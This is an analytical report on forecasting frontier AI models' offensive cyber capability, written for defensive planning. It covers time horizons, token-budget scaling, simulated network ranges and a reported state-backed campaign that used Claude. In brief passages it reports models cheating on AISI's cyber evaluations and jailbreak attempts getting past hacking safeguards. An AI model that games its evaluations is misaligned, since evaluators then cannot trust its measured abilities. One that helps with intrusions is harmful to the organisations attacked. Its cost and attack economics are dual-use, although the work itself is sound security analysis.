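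Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One unit is a little less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. At that rate, the best models gain one unit in about 22 months, or between 18 and 27 months across the interval. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, with regularly updated data and a different numerical scale.

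The pace has increased. When Ho and colleagues allowed the trend one change in slope, the best fit placed it in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. Both rates lie outside the interval for the single trend, which measures how well a straight line fits past data and does not account for a change of pace. A planner who extrapolated the old rate from April 2024 would have expected the next one-unit gain to take 34 months, but at the new rate it takes 17.

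The evidence for the acceleration is good but not conclusive. The speed-up was 1.95x, just short of the 2x threshold Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration, and in simulated data with no acceleration their method wrongly detected one 38 per cent of the time on average. But time horizons, a separate measure, seem to have started growing faster in 2024 as well. Reasoning models probably explain part of the change, though the estimated start of the acceleration is a few months before they appeared.

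A single general score also doesn't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than their general score predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Attackers need programming much more than image interpretation, so a general score may understate how much a model built for coding could help them.

### Compute, release date or capability score

A defender could base a forecast on training compute, release date or a general capability score. Pimpale and colleagues compared all three using data from 38 models. They sorted the models by release date, fitted each method to the older ones and predicted the benchmark scores of the next group. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points. For the last column, they first predicted the general capability score and then used it to predict the benchmark score.

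| Starting point | Any model | Best models, predicted directly | Best models, through a general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10.2 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 14.6 | 12.5 | 8.2 |
| General capability score, already known | 6.8 | – | – |

The general capability score is the best predictor of what a model can do once testers have examined the model. Release date is the worst predictor across all models, because developers release small and weak ones all the time. But release date combined with a general score had the smallest error in forecasting how good the best model will be by a given date. Release date is also easy to use because it is public, while developers keep training compute secret.

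Compute can be a misleading predictor of capability when training recipes differ. GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 although it probably took less training compute, so a forecaster using compute alone would have ranked them in the wrong order. Premise 2 therefore holds best for models that share a recipe, because across developers and years, other factors also make models better.

The good result for release date comes from a short test. Some of the periods that Pimpale and colleagues predicted lasted only two months, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics and science questions, but not hacking. The method can also miss a change of pace. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year.

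In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used release date and chess-style ratings to forecast results on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. They expected the best agents to reach 66 per cent in January 2026 and 90 per cent around December 2026. The 95 per cent interval for the second date ran from April 2026 to April 2029. That is twice as long as a defender's eighteen-month project, and most of it falls after December 2026. They also warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they had not allowed for growth in inference compute.

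None of the predictors in the table measures how well people use a model. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems with a simple set of tools and 62 per cent with the best public set. Its training compute, release date and general capability were the same in both cases. On Cybench, the gap between simple and careful setups was smaller, probably because fewer people had tried to improve the results. A low score on a hacking test may partly reflect how little effort went into setting up the model.

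Release date does not itself affect what a model can do. It is a proxy for growth in compute, better algorithms and everything else that improved over the same period, so a forecast based on it would keep predicting progress even if those improvements stopped. Compute is useful for checking whether the trend can continue.

The figures from Ho and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much progress at the frontier depends on growth in compute. With their average value for the effect of compute (0.168), growth of 5x a year adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. Better recipes add about 0.30, for a total of 0.57, which is close to the observed 0.55. If compute stopped growing and recipes kept improving at the same rate, the frontier would need about 40 months to gain one unit instead of 21.

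The estimate is as uncertain as the 0.168 figure, and the slowdown could be greater if efficiency gains also depend on growing compute. But even if compute stopped growing, models would probably keep improving more slowly, so defenders would have more time but would still have to plan for better models.

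## Measuring attack skill by task length and token budget

Premise 3 is that general capability brings skill at attack. To test this and see how fast that skill grows, researchers need a scale for hacking ability that keeps its meaning as models improve. AISI at first sorted its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the first model able to complete tasks meant for experts with over ten years of practice came in 2025. Nobody knows how far apart such levels are, so they show that models have improved but not whether the pace is changing. The time a person needs for a task is a more useful scale because it has a unit.

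### How to estimate a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure in March 2025 for software and other knowledge work. It found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, according to NorthSec's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (2026).

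Testers first time skilled people on a set of tasks. They then run the model on the same tasks, usually several times each, and record how often it succeeds. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer, so they fit a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the success rate against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, P is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h/4^(1/k). For example, if h is 64 minutes and k is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is 16 minutes.

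To measure progress, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential:

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

H₀ is the starting horizon, m is the number of months since then and D is the doubling time. If k is the same for every model, the 80 per cent horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, so both have the same doubling time.

A horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. A model can also sometimes complete tasks much longer than its horizon. With the values above, a model with an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes would complete a four-hour task about one time in five.

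### The AISI estimate

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the main British estimate. It used a suite of narrow tasks that each require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. Task lengths came from timed expert completions for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. The longest task would take a person about 12 hours. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80 per cent horizon of 16 minutes on tasks like those in the suite.

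In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, a figure the UK government published in December. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. To check whether any single model was responsible for the result, AISI left out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

That range is only 0.9 months wide, but it is weak evidence that the estimate will hold, since the estimate had just moved by 3.3 months. Leaving out one model shows how much the trend depends on that model, but not how the trend will change when new models arrive.

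Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which arrived in April, did much better than either doubling time implied. AISI later counted their gains among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. In May, AISI could not tell whether the gains were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

### Why other series give different doubling times

Lyptus Research, a non-profit AI safety group in Australia, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks. Ten offensive security professionals helped set the human times. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that the 50 per cent horizon doubled every 9.8 months across models released since 2019, but every 5.7 months across those since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 3.2 hours, both above the fitted trends.

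The long-run figure can be checked by arithmetic. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a horizon of 30 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. The increase from 30 seconds to 3.1 hours is 372-fold, or about 8.5 doublings. Over seven years, that is one doubling every 9.8 months.

AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's software results, using the 80 per cent horizon and models from late 2024 onwards. The result was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 with it.

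| Series | Tasks | Success rate | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3x |
| Lyptus | Hacking | 50% | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9x |
| METR, calculated by AISI | Software | 80% | Late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2x |

The starting date seems to explain most of the spread. Lyptus got both of its figures from the same study, and leaving out the early models cut the doubling time by more than four months. The success rate probably matters less, since AISI's November estimate was eight months at both 50 and 80 per cent. The series also use different tasks and somewhat different models. Starting in 2019 includes years of slower progress in the average, while starting in late 2024 leaves fewer models to fit and more noise.

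The similar pace of the AISI and METR series supports premise 3, because attack skill and software skill have grown together. But the two series are not independent, since hacking tasks require a lot of programming and both series cover models from the same few developers. They don't show that attack skill would keep growing if developers stopped improving their models' coding.

Horizons differ much more between studies than doubling times do. In June 2025, Sean Peters, who founded Lyptus, had measured a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes, with a doubling time of about five months. If that figure and the 3.1 hours were comparable, the horizon would have grown 31-fold in about eight months, but a doubling time of 5.7 months implies less than a threefold increase. Most of the difference must come from how the two studies measured horizons. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged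 that the early study had run each model once per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate human times. All of the early study's longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

Measured horizons also depend on which people set the reference times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used results from a March 2025 competition with 8,129 human teams and found that AI agents could solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour. That is ten times the horizon Peters measured three months later. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025), Peters acknowledged that his reference times could largely explain why his horizons were so far below METR's. Planners can compare doubling times across studies with some care, but combining a horizon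 from one study with a growth rate from another requires checking how each group timed its people.

### Extrapolating from sixteen minutes

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the formula gives a horizon of 16 × 2^(12/4.7), or 94 minutes, after 12 months. The table also shows projections for doubling times of eight months, the older AISI estimate, and four months, the rate that British ministers quoted to businesses in April 2026.

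| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Horizon reaches 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | May 2029 |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | November 2027 |
| 4 months | 128 minutes | 17 hours | July 2027 |

Every row starts from the same measurement, but the dates in the last column span 22 months. A defender with an eighteen-month project could finish early or late, depending on which row is right.

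All three projections were too slow. They imply horizons of 29, 45 and 54 minutes seven months after Sonnet 4.5. By then, in spring 2026, Mythos Preview was completing the suite's six longest tasks, each eight hours or more, on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token cap. GPT-5.5 completed five of the six every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI removed it.

*More compute, more capability*, AISI's follow-up from around the start of July, put the frontier's 80 per cent horizon at roughly two hours under the same cap. This and the 12-hour result can both be right, because the curve uses every task in the suite, and failures on shorter tasks pull the estimate down. Even two hours is more than twice the fastest of the three projections for April.

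### How far to trust the measure

With only six tasks at the long end, chance matters a good deal. A model that could solve 80 per cent of hacking tasks of eight hours or more would solve all six in a random sample about one time in four (0.8⁶). Mythos Preview solved all six, which is strong evidence that it can do some very long tasks but does not establish an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours. AISI accepts that a larger sample could move its estimates in either direction.

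The human times are uncertain too, and AISI had few timed attempts for those six tasks. If every listed time in the suite were double the true one, all horizons would be wrong by the same factor and the doubling time would not change, but an error that grows with task length would change it. Suppose the estimates are right for 15-minute tasks, but tasks listed at eight hours really take four, with the error growing steadily in between. Models whose horizons seemed to double five times over that range would have doubled only four times, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would really be 5.9. Progress would still be faster than AISI estimated in November 2025.

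When a model succeeds at nearly every task, testers cannot see the task length at which its success rate begins to fall. AISI uses a token cap partly to avoid this problem, because without it success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps models comparable over time but understates what the best ones can do. Longer tasks would be a better solution, but somebody has to build them and pay experts to attempt them.

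Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find difficult. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. The horizon is an average over many tasks, so a defender cannot use it to conclude that a model can't do a particular short task or that it can do a particular long one.

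Some successes may not be genuine. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets credit without solving a task as intended and nobody notices, its measured time horizon will be too long. If newer models also cheat more often, the estimated doubling time will be too short. Testers can guard against this by reading the run records and discounting successes achieved by cheating. Finding a shortcut takes some ingenuity, but one that exists only in the test setup would not help anyone break into a real network.

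AISI says that its exponential fit is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". Its evidence does not show how the pace will change, when models will reach a given threshold, or how well their skills work against defended systems. That is a good reason not to treat any date in the table above as an AISI forecast. But planning for constant capability would also rely on a forecast, and one that fits the data much worse. So far AISI has only had to revise its estimate toward faster progress. On 1 December 2026, after two OpenAI models had solved its hardest network test, it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

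### What larger token budgets reveal

The token cap affects more than the size of the horizon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) examined how far test scores depend on how much computation a model may use. The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks outside hacking. Each model was run five separate times on each task in each of two conditions.

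The researchers raised the token caps to between 5 and 30 million per run. When the text of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary to continue. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if it kept submitting essentially the same one. The feedback in one condition confirmed only that the answer had been saved, while in the other it showed whether the answer was right, and a correct answer ended the run.

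| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

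Tokens still matter on the two software benchmarks, even though the gains there were small. Testers already use large budgets for them, and AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25 per cent. HealthBench is a clearer exception, because every model stopped improving within the usual small budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

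For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's existing results from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving at the cap, which the researchers defined as gaining at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling of the budget. That is a low threshold, but even the oldest model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, met it.

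Feedback on whether an answer was right helped most where the model could use it to continue its search. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly raised the success rate by 25.2 points with feedback and by 9.3 without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success. They had hacking results only with feedback, so they could not measure how much it contributed. Feedback is fairly realistic in hacking, because an agent can often check whether an exploit has worked.

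The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average chance of at least one success from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 66 to 72 per cent on TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from the shorter runs, and some did worse with them, apparently because they could make better use of a single long run. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison for hacking tasks.

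### Why a score at one budget is a floor

Let S(B) be the share of runs in which the model finds a correct answer within B tokens. A run that succeeds within 10 million tokens has also succeeded within 50 million, so S(B) can't fall as the budget grows. If the successes are genuine, a score at one budget is therefore a lower bound on what the model can achieve with that budget or a larger one. The study's estimate is also low because McFadyen and colleagues used one simple set of tools, and an attacker might build something better.

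Under this definition, any correct answer counts, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. In tests without feedback, most benchmark scores fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer. The problem is smaller in hacking, where success is often easy to recognise.

The floor can be far below the model's real ability. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented results from the institute's work with Irregular, which also tests models' hacking skills. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens.

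AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. If that trend held, the model would need roughly 660 million tokens to reach 50 per cent. Larger budgets therefore reveal more ability, but each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

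### Capability as a function of spending

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If a $10 run succeeds 30 per cent of the time, an attacker will spend about $33 per success. Testers spend much more because they need many tasks and repeated runs to measure a success rate. Five runs of ten models on 71 tasks would cost about $35,500 at $10 a run. An attacker may need only one success, so the sums that discourage testers would not necessarily discourage a criminal.

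Irregular proposed measuring whether an attack is economical by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This cost is high when the token budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again because extra tokens only prolong runs that have already failed. A sensible attacker would choose a budget close to the one that minimizes cost per success, which may be well above the cap a tester used.

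Three measurements show how much longer the horizon becomes with a larger token budget. The GPT-5.3 Codex measurement is from the Lyptus study, as reported by The Decoder, and the other two are from AISI's follow-up.

| Model | Success rate | Horizon at the smaller budget | Horizon at the larger budget | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 3.4x |
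| A recent frontier model | 80% | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million | 6x |
| The frontier in the AISI study | 80% | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million | 7x |

The 14-hour figure needs caution because it comes partly from extending the curve beyond the longest task in AISI's suite in May, which would take a person 12 hours.

For a rough comparison of spending with time, suppose the horizon grows as a power of the token budget:

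H = H₀ × 2^(m/D) × (B/B₀)^g

Here B₀ is the token budget at which testers measured H₀. In the three rows, g ranges from 0.60 to 0.76, so doubling the budget multiplies the horizon by 1.5 to 1.7. For GPT-5.3 Codex, using five times as many tokens lengthened the horizon as much as ten months of new models would at Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months. For AISI's frontier, using twenty times as many tokens had the same effect as about 13 months of new models at a doubling time of 4.7 months. An attacker with a large token budget may therefore already be able to complete tasks that seem a year away based on a published horizon.

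This is only a rule of thumb, because each value of g comes from just two budgets. Extra tokens will not help with a task that the model cannot do at all. AISI also noted that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for every kind of software task. But when the price of tokens falls, the same money buys more of them, so attackers can do more even without a new model.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

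In its follow-up, AISI also looked for the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 hacking tasks from its own suite and 211 software tasks from METR. This minimum rose as a power of the time a person needs for the task, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI illustrated this relationship with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude, because they rise about a thousandfold from a minute to an hour, more than the exponents allow for a task 60 times as long. The relationship still explains why a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. For example, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated network that would take an expert about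 20 hours.

The cap distorts the trend as well as the level, because as models become able to do longer tasks, more of what they can do lies beyond the cap. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower cap were 4.7 months, a trend that much steeper would shorten it to about 2.9 months. AISI fitted the two trends to a shorter period than it used for its 4.7-month estimate, so the 2.9 months illustrates the size of the effect and is not a measured doubling time.

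### Newer models and later checkpoints

Until late 2025, giving hacking agents more tokens often helped little, because models lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long runs. AISI and Irregular found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budgets. Extra tokens can give a model another chance to succeed if it notices a mistake and tries something else.

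McFadyen and colleagues distinguished three ways a newer model can do better. It can solve tasks that older models could not (reach), solve the same tasks more consistently (reliability) or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). To exclude lucky successes, they counted a task as within reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. On the hacking tasks, newer models improved in all three ways, and the gains in reach and reliability came mostly on the harder tasks. Across the benchmarks as a whole, efficiency improved less consistently.

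Comparing two generations of models at a small token budget can make them look more alike than they are. The difference may appear only on hard tasks that take millions of tokens, which are the tasks a determined attacker would be most likely to use the models for. Defenders who rely on low-budget scores would then notice a new capability late.

A model can also improve without getting a new name, because developers can keep training it after outsiders have tested it. Developers save versions of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, and AISI tested two from Mythos Preview. The newer one did better on hacking tasks and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks at the time. A planner who updates a forecast only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a gain.

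## What success in a simulated network says about real ones

Premise 3 matters to defenders only if the skill that testers measure also applies to real, defended networks. The short tasks behind the time-horizon estimates are weak evidence that it does, because each task involves one small system, while a real attack usually involves many. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an agent must carry out a whole attack.

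### How a cyber range works

Testers connect simulated workstations, servers and databases into a network configured to resemble part of an organisation. They give an agent a goal, a token budget and access to the network, then leave it to work alone. In its first simulated networks, AISI also planted weaknesses that formed a route to the goal, so it knew the attack was possible and could list the steps.

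In The Last Ones, the first of these ranges, the agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company network. McFadyen and colleagues describe the route as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and the agent gets credit for each milestone it reaches. The agent has a simple set-up with common security-testing tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Counting the steps a model completes shows progress before any model completes the whole attack. No model had finished The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack, before April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average.

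A range also tests skills that short tasks leave out, such as choosing between possible next moves, using what the agent found on one machine when it reaches another, and recovering from its own mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that did well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put those tasks in order. Tests of single tasks therefore seem to overstate the risk, because they hide such failures, although Irregular concluded that they understate it. They would understate it later if a model learned to combine skills it already had while its scores on single tasks barely changed.

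### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. In April 2026 it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time on AISI's short expert-level tasks.

The model did not complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which includes operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

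A month later AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models closely. Two equally good models with nine successes between them would split them at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 more than a third of the time. Completing Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer checkpoint had improved.

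Some sceptics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. AISI also found that GPT-5.5 was close to the April version of Mythos Preview. This is a fair objection to the idea that Anthropic's model was unique, but it should not reassure defenders, because it means that two companies had models with this skill. AISI ran its own tests, so its findings do not depend on Anthropic's claims.

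AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The ranges had no defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for triggering alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. It also expected undefended ranges to become too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones.

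### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review the network's security design, as Help Net Security reported. The network has three separately managed groups of Windows machines, for office work, administration and research. Staff sign in through a single system, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. Endpoint protection software runs automatically and looks for malicious activity on each machine.

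Nobody deliberately built a route to the goal into the simulated network. According to Diario TI, which was relaying another outlet's summary, the NCSC's review did not find a complete route. The testers therefore had no known solution to compare with the models' attempts.

Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no passwords for the company's systems. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research machines. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* and an accompanying technical report.

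| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reported.

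Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, but they make a mediocre success rate unlikely. A model that solved the range 78 per cent of the time would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. The success rates do not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra, because neither model failed a completed run, but the newer model was 2.8 times as fast and cost about 60 per cent less.

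AISI spent five months preparing the test and had not expected any model released in 2026 to pass it. The Jakarta Post quoted the institute as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." The models also did things AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This makes it harder to attribute the result to the models recognising a textbook exercise.

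Short tasks had shown much less of this difference between models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of single network attack tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 94 per cent. On single tasks that involved finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they scored 100 and 85 per cent. On Zero Energy, one model won every completed run and the other won none. As in the earlier calculation with 32 steps, a modest difference on each part of an attack can determine whether the whole attack works.

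### Where the test was easier than a real attack

The most important difference between Zero Energy and a well-run company is that no person or AI system was there to investigate alarms or shut the intruder out. The range had automated endpoint protection, but without active defenders the test could not show whether a model can evade a capable security team, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged.

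Irregular's results partly support his caution. In its tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51. So the skill an attacker would need most on a defended network had barely improved, although the others had. But 52 per cent is not negligible. According to Diario TI, Haigh said the attacks would be detectable, but pointed out that detection helps only if defenders react in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would end at about half past nine on Saturday morning. Staff on duty all night would have many hours to notice it, but a company without them might not find out until Monday.

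Few public tests include an active defender, although RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they should. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a step in that direction, with one agent attacking and another defending, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. In a little over four hours, the attacking agent took full control of 11 of the 13 machines it discovered in a simulated company network of about 20. This was the better of two sessions, and the network had default and reused passwords, so the result is poor evidence about organisations with good basic security.

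A misconfigured router in Zero Energy also helped the models. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but the router let them reach protected internal services directly, though they still had no passwords. AISI called this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got inside, so the results don't show whether the models could have got in from outside. The Last Ones also starts after the intruder has gained access, which made the two ranges more alike than AISI had planned. AISI intends to fix the router and test both starting positions in the next version.

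The fault probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. It was likely available to all three, in which case only the Astra models could make full use of it.

Some of the network's protections were weaker than they could have been. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the machines were at least ten weeks behind on updates.

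These gaps may help reconcile AISI's result with Irregular's. AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network, while Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network can have strong controls in most places and still lack the one that would have stopped a particular attack. Irregular and AISI may also have given the model different amounts of time and money.

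AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public can get them to do. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got through, but a network attack takes many requests, and OpenAI applies stricter limits and monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk. The safeguards would slow an ordinary customer much more than someone who had a copy of the weights.

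### Where the test was harder than a real attack

AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Its agents used fairly simple tools, and no human expert advised them or took over when they were stuck. They had no internet access, while a real attacker's agent could look things up. Better tools, more tokens or a human partner might improve the results. The success rate on Zero Energy was already 100 per cent, so these changes could not raise it, but they could make the attack faster or cheaper. They would matter more against a network that the models cannot yet get through.

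Real networks are also often less secure than the simulated one. Haigh said that Zero Energy may be better protected than many live business networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC's figures for the year to 31 August 2026 fit that view. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or exploitation of remote services, none of which is new, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The agency helped with 337 incidents that year, 80 of them nationally significant. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* points out that even intruders linked to states often used flaws for which a patch already existed.

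Those figures also show a step that Zero Energy left out, which is getting into the network. The model was already connected when the test began, while a real attacker first has to get in by a route of this kind. How much this matters depends on the target. Getting in may be a small obstacle if a company has unpatched software on the internet.

A real network may be harder or easier to attack than Zero Energy, depending on its size and design. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to check who is signing in. A model that succeeded in the simulation might do worse in an unfamiliar environment, or in a large network where the valuable data is hard to find. But a large organisation also has old systems, forgotten accounts and employees who make mistakes, which give an intruder more chances and which AISI left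 out of the simulation.

An attacker who is after money does not need to break into any particular company. Suppose a criminal group already has a way into many networks, each attack costs $168 in tokens, and only one in fifty succeeds. Each success would then cost about $8,400 in tokens. The one-in-fifty figure is invented, and the sum leaves out the cost of getting in, but it shows why a low success rate against real networks would not make such attacks uneconomic. RAND's researchers also saw one AI model use progress that a different model had made in an earlier attack, so an organisation that only partly cleaned up after an intrusion could make the next one cheaper.

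### Evidence from real networks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the campaign as the first publicly documented case in which state-backed attackers relied on a frontier model to carry out most of an intrusion.

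The evidence for AI's role in the campaign is fairly good, but most of it comes from one company. Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so it was well placed to see what the group asked for and what the model did. It had a less direct view of what happened inside the targets' networks, and its attribution to China is an assessment. The number of targets also overstates the number of successful break-ins.

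The campaign took place at least five months before any model completed The Last Ones. A model was already doing much of the work in real intrusions when no model could get through an undefended simulated network alone. The human operators probably explain the difference, since people can choose the targets and take over where the model fails. A planner who waits for a model to complete a range unaided may therefore be waiting too long.

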